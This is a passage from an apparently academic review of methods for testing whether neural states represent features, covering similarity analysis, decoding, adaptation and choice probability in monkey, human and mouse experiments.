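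Four stimuli are too few for a real test. There are only three ways to sort them into two pairs, so a random sorting has a one in three chance of being correct. Ten objects under two lights give twenty stimuli, and there are more than 650 million ways to sort those into pairs.

The choice of distance also matters. The most common one is one minus the correlation between two patterns, which ignores differences in overall strength. If ripe fruit evoked the pattern (2, 4, 6) and unripe fruit (1, 2, 3), this distance would be zero, even though a later stage could easily use the difference. The distance can also be too large. If neither of two stimuli evokes a response, their patterns contain only noise, so the correlation is near 0 and the distance near 1, as if the brain distinguished them sharply.

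### Noise in the distances

Noise makes measured distances too large on average. Two measurements of the same state will differ, and a distance cannot be negative, so the errors don't average out to zero. If dim light produced noisier recordings than bright light, the noise alone would make states evoked in dim light seem further apart.

Cross-validated distances remove this bias by using two independent sets of recordings. Suppose an object evokes the same state under both lights, so the true distance is zero. In the first set of recordings, noise makes the two states differ by (0.6, −0.8), which gives a squared distance of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. In the second set, they differ by (0.5, 0.3). The experimenter multiplies the two differences entry by entry, rather than squaring either one, and adds the products, which gives 0.30 − 0.24 = 0.06. Noise in one set is unrelated to noise in the other,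 so these sums average out to zero over many repetitions. A real difference appears in both sets, so its contribution does not average out. Single estimates can be negative, and experimenters have to keep those in the average, because discarding them would bring the bias back.

This works only if the sets are independent. Brain scanners measure slow changes in blood oxygen, so the signal from one stimulus overlaps with the signal from the next. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) showed in *Representational structure or task structure?* that the usual procedure, estimating each pattern by linear regression and then comparing the estimates, introduces spurious structure into the similarity matrix. An experimenter who always showed an object in sunshine and then immediately in shade might find similar patterns because of the timing. Randomising the order and comparing patterns only across separate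 scanning runs both reduce this risk.

Even the true hypothesis will not correlate perfectly with noisy data, so researchers estimate a noise ceiling, the best fit that any hypothesis could achieve with the data at hand. One way is to compare each person's matrix with the average of everyone else's. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) presents software that does this. A hypothesis that reaches a correlation of 0.30 has explained most of what people's matrices share if those matrices correlate with one another at about 0.35, but has missed most of it if they correlate at 0.80. The ceiling covers only what people have in common, so a hypothesis can reach it without explaining how individuals differ.

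### Object categories in monkeys and people

In *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) used the method to compare two species. They showed two monkeys and four people the same 92 images of isolated objects. The images included faces, bodies, and natural and artificial objects. Electrodes recorded from 674 neurons, one at a time, in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that helps to recognise objects. A scanner measured activity in 316 voxels, small blocks of tissue about two millimetres across, in the corresponding region of the human brain.

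The 92 images form 4,186 pairs, and the researchers calculated a distance for each pair in each species. They compared the species this way because nobody can match a monkey's neuron to a block of human tissue that contains a vast number of neurons. The monkey and human distances had a correlation of 0.49. Fewer than one in 10,000 random shufflings of the labels produced a correlation that high.

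In both species, the patterns formed one cluster for animate things and another for inanimate things, with smaller clusters for faces and bodies among the animate ones. The researchers did not impose these groups. The patterns also matched across species on finer distinctions, with a correlation of 0.51 among animate things and 0.20 among inanimate ones. They did not match on which human faces were most alike (−0.05), but there were only 66 pairs of faces. Of all the images, an aubergine and the back of a human head were placed least consistently across the two species, and they were the only two that people later described as ambiguous.

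To see where in the brain the categories appeared, the researchers ranked the distances in each human region from 0 to 100. They subtracted the average rank of pairs within a category (both animate or both inanimate) from the average rank of pairs with one of each. The difference was 36 points in inferior temporal cortex and 2 to 7 in early visual cortex, depending on how much of that area they included. Simple models based on colour, silhouette or a simulation of the primary visual cortex did not produce the clusters either.

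This is good evidence that the later region tracks more than those simple visual properties. But each object appeared in only one image, always at the same position and size. The study therefore shows that states are similar across members of a category, but does not test whether the state for one object stays the same when the light or viewpoint changes.

*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, by Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, raises another objection to the match between species. It argues that the method has produced contradictory findings, especially in comparisons between primate brains and artificial networks. If two features go together in the stimuli, a system that follows one of them can have nearly the same matrix as a system that follows the other. The last two rows of the table of distances show that when object and light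 both change, the distance is 5 in both systems. An experimenter who showed only A1 and B2 would therefore conclude that the two systems were alike. Similarly, monkeys and people could have similar matrices because they group objects in the same way, or because their brains follow different properties that happened to coincide in these 92 images.

### Cross-condition decoding

A decoder is a classifier that predicts the stimulus from an internal state. In the two systems with objects A and B, a decoder trained under light 1 works under light 2 in the first system but fails in the second. In the first system, the decoder learns that the first neuron fires more than the second for A and less for B, and this rule classifies both objects correctly under light 2. In the second system, A1 is (5, 1) and B1 is (5, 2), so the decoder can use only the second neuron, and it learns to classify an object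 as A when that neuron's rate is below 1.5. Under light 2, that neuron fires at 5 for A and 4 for B, so the decoder classifies both objects as B and is right half the time, no better than guessing.

In 2005, Chou Hung and colleagues applied this test to neurons in the monkey inferior temporal cortex. They trained decoders on responses to objects shown at one position and size, then tested them on the same objects at other positions and sizes. About a hundred neurons were enough to identify an object or its category, even from 12.5 milliseconds of activity, and the decoders still worked when the position or size changed. A population can pass this test even if no single neuron does. Pohl and colleagues cite work on the primary visual cortex in which individual neurons' responses changed with contrast, but researchers could decode a pattern's orientation from the whole population at any contrast.

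A decoder's failure to generalize to new conditions is harder to interpret than its success. Suppose bright light raises every neuron's firing rate by 4 and changes nothing else. A decoder that learned a fixed threshold in dim light could then fail in bright light, even though the responses to the two objects still differ in exactly the same way. Subtracting the average response under each light would make the decoder work again, but an experimenter who does this assumes that later stages of the brain can make a similar correction.

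### Decoders that are too weak or too flexible

A decoder's accuracy gives a lower bound on sensitivity. If a decoder assigns a probability of 0.8 to the right answer on every held-out trial, it leaves −log₂ 0.8 = 0.32 bits of uncertainty per trial. With two equally likely answers, sensitivity is therefore at least 1 − 0.32 = 0.68. The true value here is 1, because the decoder assigns the right answer the higher probability on every trial, even though that probability is lower than it should be.

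A linear decoder relies on a single weighted sum of the firing rates. Even after training on all four states of the second system, it can classify at most three correctly, because the line joining A1 to A2 crosses the line joining B1 to B2. An experimenter who used only linear decoders might conclude that the system had hardly any information about the object. A more flexible decoder could classify all four correctly by using the first neuron to work out which light was on, then applying a different threshold to the second neuron in each light.

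That success would not show that the states stay alike when the object stays the same, because the decoder itself would be correcting for the light. Flexible decoders can also fit chance patterns in a small dataset, so experimenters test them on trials they did not use for training. An experimenter should use the best decoder the data will support to find out how much information a state carries, but a deliberately simple one to find out whether a later stage could read the feature easily.

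Decoders also create a problem for claims about invariance, because each decoding result gives only a lower bound on the information in the state. If a decoder recovers the object well and the light badly, the state may still carry information about the light in a form that this decoder can't use. The state could even carry more information about the light than about the object.

A distance matrix avoids some of these choices. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that a linear decoder measures the states along a single direction, whereas the distances between all pairs of states capture what any linear decoder could find, if the experimenter first rescales the data so that noise is equal in all directions.

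### Adaptation

Neurons usually respond less to a stimulus when it repeats, and respond strongly again when a feature they are sensitive to changes. Experimenters can use this adaptation to find out which changes a brain region responds to.

The technique is particularly useful with brain scanners, because each voxel contains many neurons. Suppose half of the neurons in a voxel respond to a fruit only in sunshine and half only in shade. The total signal is the same in both lights, so the voxel seems insensitive to the lighting, although each neuron in it is sensitive. Adaptation can reveal this sensitivity. After several views of the fruit in sunshine, the sunshine neurons respond weakly, but the shade neurons have not adapted, so the signal recovers when the fruit appears in shade. If the same neurons responded in both lights, the signal would stay weak.

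Suppose a region's signal is 60 when the same picture of a fruit repeats and 100 when every picture shows a different fruit. If the signal is 64 when the same fruit appears in different light, it has recovered a tenth of the way to 100, and the region is largely invariant to light. If the signal is 90 when the viewpoint changes, it has recovered three quarters of the way.

Kalanit Grill-Spector and colleagues used this method in 1999 to study the lateral occipital complex, a region of the human brain that responds more to objects than to textures or scrambled images. They found that the signal fell steadily as images repeated more often within a block. They then showed the same object repeatedly while changing its size, position, lighting or viewpoint. The signal stayed weaker when size or position changed than when lighting or viewpoint changed, so the region was more invariant to size and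 position. In the rear part of the region, the signal recovered substantially after each of the four changes, but it recovered less in a part further forward and lower down, in the fusiform gyrus.

This result is mixed for the example of the monkey and the fruit. The region's response is partly invariant to size and position on the retina, which are proximal features, and this suggests that the region follows something closer to the object. But changing the light, the nuisance that matters most in the example, restored much of the response.

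Adaptation can be a misleading measure. In 2006, Hiromasa Sawamura and colleagues recorded from single neurons in the monkey inferior temporal cortex that responded to two different objects. Showing one object and then the other weakened the response less than showing the same object twice. In a brain scan, this smaller reduction would have looked like evidence that different neurons responded to the two objects, even though the same neurons responded to both. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues found in 2008 that adaptation to faces was weaker when people had little reason to expect a repetition, so part of the effect seems to depend on prediction. Attention may also drop when the same picture is repeated.

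### Choosing a method

Information measures suit single cells and small groups of cells, where an experimenter can collect enough trials to estimate the probabilities. They are the most direct way to separate a target feature from a nuisance feature that is partly correlated with it.

Cross-condition decoding suits experiments with a few clear categories and many trials of each, when the question is whether a decoder trained on one appearance still works on another. Representational similarity analysis makes better use of the data when there are dozens of stimuli and only a few showings of each. It also simplifies comparisons between species, or between a brain and an artificial network, because researchers do not have to match the parts of one system to those of the other. However, it measures specificity poorly, because averaging over repeated showings hides the variability that the stimulus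 does not explain.

Adaptation is worth the extra assumptions mainly when the measuring instrument combines signals from cells that may respond to different things. Recording from cells one at a time is usually better when possible.

### Neurons that respond to one person

In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported recordings from eight people with epilepsy, who had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe to locate the source of their seizures. This part of the brain, which includes the hippocampus, receives information from the visual areas and is essential for forming memories. In a first session, the researchers showed each patient around 90 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. They identified the people and things that had triggered a response in at least one unit (a single neuron or a small cluster of neurons). In a later session, they showed three to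 eight different pictures of each.

Of the 993 units they recorded, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded in the same way to different pictures of one particular person or thing. One unit responded to seven different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to about 80 other pictures. Another responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, photographs of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name. It did not respond to pictures of Catwoman that did not show Berry.

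It is very hard to argue that the Berry unit followed a proximal feature, because no property of the light reaching the eye is shared by a photograph of her and the letters of her name but absent from other photographs and other names. In later work, the same group found units that also responded when the patient heard a person's name. Pohl and colleagues consider invariance to the type of stimulus especially strong evidence that a state represents a feature. They consider its absence weaker evidence against this, because a brain might represent the same feature separately in vision and in hearing.

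But about 90 pictures are a tiny sample of what a person can recognise, so the experiment provides little evidence about specificity. Quian Quiroga later reported that the Aniston unit also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*. The unit may therefore have responded to a set of associated people, or to something about the series. Someone who reads Berry's name is not seeing her, so these units' responses seem closer to thinking of a person, or remembering her, than to the perceptual constancy that lets a monkey see the same fruit in a different light.

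### Whether imaging patterns are only stand-ins

A more general criticism of studies with scanners is that they don't measure the vehicles of representation, the physical states that carry content as ink carries the content of a sentence. If neurons cause an animal to reach for a fruit, the vehicle should be some pattern of activity among them. Scanners instead record voxels, which are blocks marked out by software, and each voxel's value comes from the oxygen in the blood. No neuron receives that value as input. The philosopher Frances Egan has argued that there are no representations without vehicles, so a critic can conclude that imaging experiments never find representations. *Neuronal tuning and population representations of shape and category* makes the related practical point that scanners' limited resolution does not allow strong conclusions about what individual neurons respond to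 without further assumptions.

The philosopher Adina Roskies accepted in 2021 that voxels are not vehicles, but argued that patterns across voxels are proxies for vehicles. A scanner can detect a reliable difference between two stimuli only if the neurons that respond to them are unevenly spread through the tissue. The pattern therefore shows that suitable groups of neurons exist and roughly where they are, but not which neurons belong to them. The comparison of monkeys and people supports her argument, because the two matrices resembled each other even though one came from single neurons and the other from blood oxygen.

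She also points to an experiment that hardly any psychologist dismisses. In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same three-dimensional shape. The time people took to answer rose in proportion to the angle between the shapes, as if they were turning one of them in their minds. Many psychologists inferred that people have mental representations of three-dimensional shapes, although reaction times give no access to a vehicle, while imaging at least provides a location. This is a fair reply to anyone who accepts reaction times as evidence and rejects imaging, but a critic could reject both.

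Roskies thinks another gap is more serious. Imaging doesn't provide even a proxy for later processes' use of the information, so she calls the patterns "provisional representations". Connecting the patterns with what people do can narrow this gap. In 2014, Ian Charest and colleagues calculated a distance matrix for each person from responses to familiar objects, and found that differences between people's matrices predicted differences in how similar those people judged the objects to be. This link makes it more likely that the brain uses what the patterns reveal, though a correlation cannot prove that it does.

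## Predicting behaviour towards the feature from the internal state

A classifier that reads ripeness from a monkey's neurons has advantages that the rest of the monkey's brain may lack. It receives the activity of every recorded neuron at once, and the experimenter trains it on fruit already labelled as ripe or unripe. Those neurons might have no route to the brain areas that control reaching, or their signals might arrive too late to affect the reach. Baker and colleagues describe this as a question of availability, because a state that cannot influence later areas cannot help produce behaviour. The monkey might also have a better guide, such as smell, and choose fruit by that while its visual neurons track ripeness without affecting the choice.

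To find out whether a system uses an internal state, researchers first test whether the state predicts behaviour. The result means little unless the behaviour concerns the feature in question. For example, a monkey in front of a fruit does many things unrelated to the fruit's ripeness.

### Behaviour directed at a feature

Light shone into a person's eye makes the pupil shrink. The response follows a feature of the world, the brightness of the light, but it is always the same movement and it happens whatever the person wants. Behaviour directed at a feature is more flexible:

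- It changes when the feature changes and the rest of the scene does not. The monkey reaches for the ripe fruit and leaves the unripe one beside it.
- It survives a change of movement. A monkey that can pick out ripe fruit with one hand can also do so with the other, or by looking.
- It depends on the animal's goals. A monkey that has eaten its fill stops reaching, although the fruit is as ripe as before.

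Experimenters can change which movement goes with each judgement by reversing the response mapping, the rule that connects the two. Suppose a monkey learns to press a left lever for ripe fruit and a right lever for unripe fruit. A cell that fires before every left press might respond to ripeness, or it might just help move the arm to the left. If the experimenter reverses the rule, a cell that responds to ripeness will fire before right presses, while a cell that helps move the arm left will still fire before left presses.

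A stricter version changes the rule at random from trial to trial and reveals it only after the fruit has gone, so the monkey has to judge the fruit before it can plan a movement. In 2011, Sharath Bennur and Joshua Gold used a changing rule with monkeys that judged the direction of moving dots and answered with an eye movement. They recorded from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), which is involved in planning eye movements, and found distinct signals for the judgement and the movement. Such a test needs at least two possible movements. *Sequence Learning Induces Selectivity to Multiple Task Parameters in Mouse Somatosensory Cortex*, a study of mice that either responded to a stimulus or withheld the response, notes that its design cannot separate the decision to act from the choice of a particular action.

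To test whether behaviour depends on goals, experimenters can make its outcome less desirable. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then followed one of the foods with an injection that caused nausea. When later given the lever again, rats whose earned food had been paired with nausea pressed less than those whose free food had. The lever delivered no food during this test, so the rats could not have learned from the test that pressing led to something unpleasant. They must have combined what they knew about the lever with the food's new value. Adams reported the following year that rats with much more training kept pressing after the same treatment, a persistence that psychologists call a habit.

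Pennartz and colleagues require goal-directed behaviour to pass both this devaluation test and a test in which the action no longer affects the outcome. If a rat receives food in 10 per cent of the seconds when it presses and 10 per cent of the seconds when it does not, pressing gains it nothing, so a rat that presses to get food should press less.

An animal can fail these tests and still represent the feature. An overtrained rat still has to find the lever, so something in its brain must track the lever's location. Devaluation is more useful for sorting states by their role. If a monkey has eaten figs until it is tired of them, a cell that still distinguishes ripe figs from unripe ones could be involved in perception, whereas a cell that has stopped responding probably has more to do with wanting figs.

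### Choice probability

A monkey shown the same half-ripe fruit many times will sometimes treat it as ripe and sometimes as unripe, and its neurons will fire a little differently each time. If a neuron helps produce the choice, its firing should be correlated with the choice. Changes in the stimulus can't explain this correlation, because the stimulus is the same every time.

Choice probability measures this relation. It is the probability that an observer who sees only the neuron's firing rates on two trials, one that ended in each choice, could tell which was which. The observer guesses that the higher rate came before the choice that the neuron prefers:

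choice probability = P(r₁ > r₂) + ½ P(r₁ = r₂)

Here r₁ is the firing rate on a trial that ended in the preferred choice, and r₂ is the rate on a trial that ended in the other choice. Suppose a neuron that prefers ripe fruit fires at 12, 14 and 16 spikes a second on three trials before the monkey chooses "ripe", and at 10, 12 and 15 on three trials before it chooses "unripe". Pairing each "ripe" trial with each "unripe" trial gives nine pairs.

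| Rate before "ripe" | Against 10 | Against 12 | Against 15 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | win | tie | loss | 1.5 |
| 14 | win | win | loss | 2 |
| 16 | win | win | win | 3 |

The scores add up to 6.5, so the choice probability is 6.5/9, or 0.72. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that the rates predict the choices perfectly. A value below 0.5 means that the neuron fires more before its non-preferred choice.

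Six trials are far too few to trust a value of 0.72. There are 20 ways to divide these six rates into two groups of three, and 5 of them give a value at least that high, so a neuron unrelated to the choice would score that high by chance a quarter of the time.

Pooling trials from different stimuli gives more data, but it can push the choice probability above chance even when the neuron's firing rate doesn't predict the choice for any single stimulus. Suppose a neuron always fires at a rate of 30 to a ripe fruit and 10 to an unripe one, and the monkey chooses correctly on 9 of 10 trials with each. The rate never varies for a given stimulus, so it cannot predict the choice, and the choice probability is 0.5. If the experimenter pools the 20 trials, the choice probability rises to 0.90, because ripe fruit cause both high rates and "ripe" choices. Researchers avoid this by rescaling the rates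 for each stimulus to have the same mean and spread before pooling them.

### Motion-sensitive neurons

*A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons* (Britten, Newsome and colleagues, 1996) reports measurements of choice probability for 299 neurons in area MT, the motion-sensitive region, of four monkeys. Each monkey watched a cloud of dots for two seconds. Some of the dots moved together, either in the neuron's preferred direction or in the opposite one, while the rest appeared at random positions. The monkey then looked at one of two targets to report the direction. When few enough dots moved together, it made many mistakes. On some trials no dots moved together, so neither answer was right.

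For all the neurons combined, the choice probability was about 0.55 for motion in the preferred direction and for no net motion, and 0.534 for motion in the opposite direction. These values are only slightly above 0.5, but the difference is extremely unlikely to be due to chance because the data come from tens of thousands of trials. On average, the neurons fired about 7 per cent more before a choice of their preferred direction. Only about a quarter of individual neurons had a choice probability that differed reliably from 0.5, and the estimate for a single neuron stabilised only with roughly 100 trials for each choice.

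The researchers checked several other explanations. Random dots differ from one showing to the next, so a cloud might have contained slightly more rightward motion on the trials when the monkey chose right. But the choice probability stayed about the same when every trial showed identical dots. The monkeys' eyes might also have drifted after the motion they thought they saw, but following the dots would have slowed the dots' movement across the retina and lowered the firing rate, which is the reverse of what happened. Finally, the monkeys might have been more alert on some trials, making both the neuron and the monkey more accurate, but that could not explain the results on trials with no net motion, which had no correct answer.

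The experimenters also changed the task so that the neuron's signals became less relevant. When they moved the dots outside the part of the visual field that the neuron responded to, the relation between the neuron's activity and the monkey's choice vanished or slightly reversed in 33 neurons. When they turned the dots' path by about 90 degrees, so that the neuron responded nearly equally to the two directions the monkey had to distinguish, the relation weakened in 45 neurons. So the neurons' activity was related to the choice mainly when it carried information that could help the monkey choose.

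### A picture with two interpretations

In 1998 David Bradley, Grace Chang and Richard Andersen showed two monkeys a flat projection of dots on a transparent, rotating cylinder. Some dots moved left and others right, and either group could appear to be in front. Viewers see a three-dimensional cylinder, but it can seem to turn one way in one showing and the other way in the next, even though the picture is the same. The experimenters could make the direction unambiguous by adding binocular disparity, a small difference between the images in the two eyes that indicates depth.

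Of the 109 MT neurons they recorded, 68 responded more to one direction of rotation than the other when disparity specified the direction. They then compared responses to the same stimulus when the monkeys reported different rotations, including responses to cylinders with no disparity. The firing of 34 of the 68 neurons differed with the report, and 27 of those 34 fired more when the monkey reported the neuron's preferred rotation.

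Dodd, Krug and colleagues (2001), in *Perceptually Bistable Three-Dimensional Figures Evoke High Choice Probabilities in Cortical Area MT*, repeated the experiment with 93 neurons and found a mean choice probability of 0.67 for the ambiguous cylinder. They ruled out eye movements, a general preference for one answer, and attention to a particular location as explanations. The mean was higher than for the cloud of dots, and they suggest that either fewer neurons contribute to this judgement or their fluctuations are more strongly correlated.

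The result is directly relevant to aboutness because the neurons' activity varies with how the monkey interprets the cylinder's direction of rotation, even when the two-dimensional stimulus is the same.

### Choices predicted from the primary visual cortex

Hendrikje Nienborg and Bruce Cumming found in 2006 that the activity of neurons in V2, the second cortical stage of vision, predicted monkeys' judgements of depth from disparity, but the activity of neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) did not. V1 has many neurons sensitive to disparity, but they are scattered, whereas V2 neurons with similar disparity preferences lie close together and form a map.

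Nienborg and Cumming (2014), in *Decision-Related Activity in Sensory Neurons May Depend on the Columnar Architecture*, proposed that whether neurons predict an animal's judgements of a feature depends on whether their brain area has a map of that feature. V1 has a map of orientation, so its neurons should predict judgements of orientation. The researchers trained two monkeys to report a stimulus's orientation with an eye movement, and the neurons predicted the reports above chance, even when the stimulus had no overall orientation. *Predicting perceptual decisions from the activity of individual sensory neurons*, a conference abstract by Nienborg, gives a mean choice probability of 0.55. Pohl and colleagues also cite a study that used a deep neural network to predict monkeys' classifications of orientation from the activity of groups of V1 neurons. The predictions still worked when the monkeys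 saw exactly the same stimulus repeatedly.

The contrast between depth and orientation could arise even if the brain uses V1's information about both. Neighbouring neurons tend to fluctuate together. When neighbours also share a preference, their fluctuations push the decision the same way, so each neuron's activity predicts the choice better. Neurons that share a preference but are scattered could contribute just as much to the decision without individually predicting the choice.

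A monkey can also judge well when the activity of its recorded neurons doesn't correlate with its choices. Goris, Ziemba and colleagues (2017), in *Dissociation of choice formation and choice-correlated activity in macaque visual cortex*, recorded from V1 and V2 while two monkeys made fine judgements of orientation. Both monkeys performed well and had sensitive neurons, but only one had neurons whose activity correlated with its choices. A choice probability of 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that the brain does not use a state.

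### Error trials

On correct trials, a monkey's choice matches the stimulus, so an experimenter who looks only at those trials cannot tell whether a cell follows the choice or the stimulus. Suppose a cell fires at 20 spikes a second when the monkey is about to choose "ripe" and at 10 otherwise, whether or not the fruit is ripe. If the monkey is right 90 per cent of the time, the cell averages 19 spikes a second for ripe fruit and 11 for unripe fruit, so it looks well tuned to ripeness.

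Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2017), in *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons*, found a case like this in monkeys that judged their own direction of movement. Neurons in MSTd (next to MT) and the ventral intraparietal area had similar tuning during the task. When the researchers separated the contributions of stimulus and choice, the tuning in MSTd came mainly from the stimulus, while choice-related signals dominated in the ventral intraparietal area.

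Errors are especially useful in combination with a swapped response mapping. In the lever task, "ripe" means left under the original rule and right under the swapped one. A ripe fruit would then have these effects on three cells, if every error comes from misjudging the fruit:

| Trial with a ripe fruit | Monkey presses | Cell that follows the fruit | Cell that follows the judgement "ripe" | Cell that follows left movements |
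|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule, correct | Left | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Original rule, error | Right | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| Swapped rule, correct | Right | Fires | Fires | Silent |
| Swapped rule, error | Left | Fires | Silent | Fires |

All three cells behave identically in the first row. Only the cell that follows the judgement shows the pattern expected of a misrepresentation, because it responds to the ripe fruit as it would to an unripe one, and the monkey acts accordingly.

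Such a state is still only a candidate. A monkey may represent the fruit correctly but press the wrong lever because it has forgotten the current rule, prefers one lever, or has lost interest in the task. The cell's activity might also reflect a judgement already made elsewhere in the brain. The case is stronger if the state fails to match the stimulus early in the trial, and if these mismatches predict errors under both rules.

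The rotating cylinders also provide errors, because a little added disparity makes one direction of rotation correct and the monkeys sometimes report the other. At each disparity, the 27 neurons that Bradley's group had singled out fired more when the monkeys reported the neurons' preferred rotation, even if the report was wrong. They also fired more when the disparity specified that rotation, so their firing did not depend only on the monkeys' choice. This evidence is not quite independent, because the researchers had selected these neurons for firing that correlated with the monkeys' reports.

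### Intersection information

A state can carry information about both the target feature *s* and the behaviour *b* without connecting them. For example, one neuron might fire when the fruit is ripe and another when the monkey is hungry, while hunger alone determines whether the monkey reaches. If the fruit is equally likely to be ripe or unripe, and the monkey is equally likely to reach or not, the pair of neurons carries one bit about the fruit and one bit about the reach, but the information about the fruit does not affect the reach.

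Intersection information is the part of an internal state's information about the feature that also informs the choice. Stefano Panzeri and colleagues developed the idea in 2017, and Pohl and colleagues recommend it for considering *s*, *r* and *b* together instead of in pairs. In the example it is zero because the reach carries no information about ripeness.

A simple way to look for such a link is to check whether the value decoded from the internal state is wrong on the same trials as the animal's choice. Suppose a decoder reads ripeness correctly from the internal state on 80 of 100 trials, and the monkey also chooses correctly on 80.

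| | Monkey correct when the decoder is right | Monkey correct when the decoder is wrong | Decoder and monkey agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| State linked to the choice | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 84 of 100 |
| No link | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 68 of 100 |

Even with no link between them, the state predicts the choice on 68 per cent of trials, because both usually match the fruit. An experimenter who measured only how well *r* predicts *s* and *b* would therefore get good results even for a state that the monkey never used. The evidence for a link is that the monkey's accuracy falls from 90 to 40 per cent when the state is misleading.

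The comparison has to hold the stimulus constant, because deep shade on a fruit could cause both the decoder and the monkey to make errors that are otherwise unconnected. Pohl and colleagues point out that even then, observation alone cannot rule out an unrecorded state that affects both the decoder's output and the monkey's behaviour.

### Feedback from the decision

A neuron's activity may correlate with a choice because the neuron influences the choice, but Macke and Nienborg describe other possible explanations in *Choice signals in sensory cortex*. The choice may influence the neuron through feedback, a common input may affect both, or the neuron may be connected to other neurons that influence the choice. Effects of events on the previous trial may also carry over into the next one.

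Britten and colleagues used the timing of the difference in firing to argue that feedback from the decision did not cause it. A decision takes time to form, so its effects should build up gradually. In their data, the difference appeared within about 50 milliseconds of the start of the response and stayed roughly constant for the full two seconds.

Nienborg and Cumming (2009), in *Decision-related activity in sensory neurons reflects more than a neuron's causal effect*, tested the causal account in V2 with a stimulus whose disparity changed randomly from moment to moment, so they could measure how strongly the stimulus at each moment influenced the monkey's judgement of depth. If neurons are related to the choice because they pass the stimulus on to the decision, this influence should rise and fall together with the relation between neurons and choices. Instead, the influence of the stimulus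 declined during the trial while the relation between neurons and choices grew. The choice was also related to a change in the neurons' gain (how strongly they respond to a given stimulus), which resembles the effect of attention. The results fit a signal that comes back from later areas once the monkey has begun to favour one answer.

The findings may be less opposed than they look. Urai and Murphy (2016), in *Sensory integration dynamics in a hierarchical network explains choice probabilities*, comment on a model of MT by Klaus Wimmer and colleagues that contains both processes. In the model, fluctuations in sensory neurons drive the choice early in the trial and feedback takes over later, so the relation between neural activity and choice can look constant even though its cause changes. *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* (2024) found both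 kinds of time course in one monkey. Choice-related signals appeared early in V2 and stayed level, but their timing in V1 strongly suggested feedback. Chicharro, Panzeri and Haefner (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses*, recommend measuring how the relation varies with stimulus strength, because a single average for each neuron hides that variation.

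Early activity is therefore better evidence of use than activity late in the trial. A state shaped by feedback can still be about the feature. The brain may use its provisional judgement to interpret later input, in which case the returning signal is part of how the monkey represents the fruit. Feedback only means that a high choice probability does not measure how much the neuron contributed to the choice.

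### Noise that neurons share

Suppose a monkey bases its choice on the average of 10,000 equally good neurons, and the neurons fluctuate independently. Each one has so little influence that it should hardly predict the choice at all. If the fluctuations follow a bell curve and the two choices are equally common, choice probability depends only on the correlation ρ between the neuron's rate and the signal that determines the choice:

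choice probability = ½ + (2/π) arcsin(ρ/√2)

For one of 10,000 independent neurons, ρ is 0.01 and the choice probability is about 0.505, which is far too close to the chance value of 0.5 to detect the difference in a normal experiment. If every pair of neurons instead has a correlation of 0.1, each neuron's rate rises and falls with the pool's average, so ρ becomes about 0.32 and the choice probability becomes 0.64.

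A neuron that contributes nothing to the decision but shares the same noise would also have a correlation of about 0.32 with the pool's average and a choice probability of 0.64. An experimenter could not use these measures to distinguish it from the neurons that contribute to the decision.

Shadlen, Britten and colleagues (1996), in *A computational analysis of the relationship between neuronal and behavioral responses*, simulated how pools of MT neurons could produce the monkeys' choices, so shared noise has been part of the theory almost from the beginning. The control experiments in MT do not settle whether the recorded neuron contributed to the choice or only fluctuated with its neighbours. Moving the dots to another part of the visual field makes the monkey rely on different neurons, which probably share less noise with the recorded one, so the relation between the recorded neuron's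 activity and the monkey's choice would disappear in either case.

In 2018 Adrian Bondy, Ralf Haefner and Bruce Cumming recorded from groups of V1 neurons while monkeys made different discriminations about the same kind of visual input. The pattern of correlations between neurons changed with the task, which suggests that much of the shared noise in V1 comes from feedback. Choice probability is therefore better evidence about a group of neurons that fluctuate together than about any one neuron in it.

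### Movement signals

Most animals in these experiments respond by moving, and the brain begins to prepare a movement before it happens. In 2025 the International Brain Laboratory published recordings from 621,733 neurons across 279 brain areas in 139 mice. The mice saw a striped patch on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. Information about the patch appeared first in the visual areas and later in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain that also carried information about the choice. Activity related to the coming movement appeared in almost all of the recorded areas.

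In a task like this, the mouse turns the wheel in one direction when the patch is on the left of the screen and in the other when it is on the right. A decoder could predict the mouse's choice from most of the brain, including many areas that may have no role in judging where the patch is. Recording more neurons doesn't help rule those areas out, because it mainly adds places where the movement can be detected.

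The best way to guard against mistaking a movement signal for a perceptual one is to change the response mapping, as Bennur and Gold did, but the experiments that compared MT neurons with monkeys' choices kept the mapping fixed. Their main safeguard is that different neurons prefer different directions. A general signal for "about to look left" would raise neurons' firing regardless of their preferred directions, so it would not produce choice probabilities consistently above 0.5. A movement signal could do that only if it reached each neuron according to its preference.

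Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021), in *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, also trained mice to report a visual judgement by steering a wheel. They found activity related to movement across the whole upper surface of the cortex, but switching off a small region biased the mice's choices only if the region was in visual cortex or one frontal area. The contrast is sharper in monkeys, where neurons in LIP predict judgements of motion much better than neurons in MT do, yet silencing LIP left those judgements intact while silencing MT severely impaired them.

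## Altering the internal state to see whether the behaviour changes

Pohl and colleagues write that "use implies causality", and the most direct way to test a causal claim is to change the supposed cause. Silencing brain areas in monkeys, for example, showed that their judgements of motion depend more on MT than on LIP, whereas recordings alone would have suggested the opposite.

### What an intervention adds

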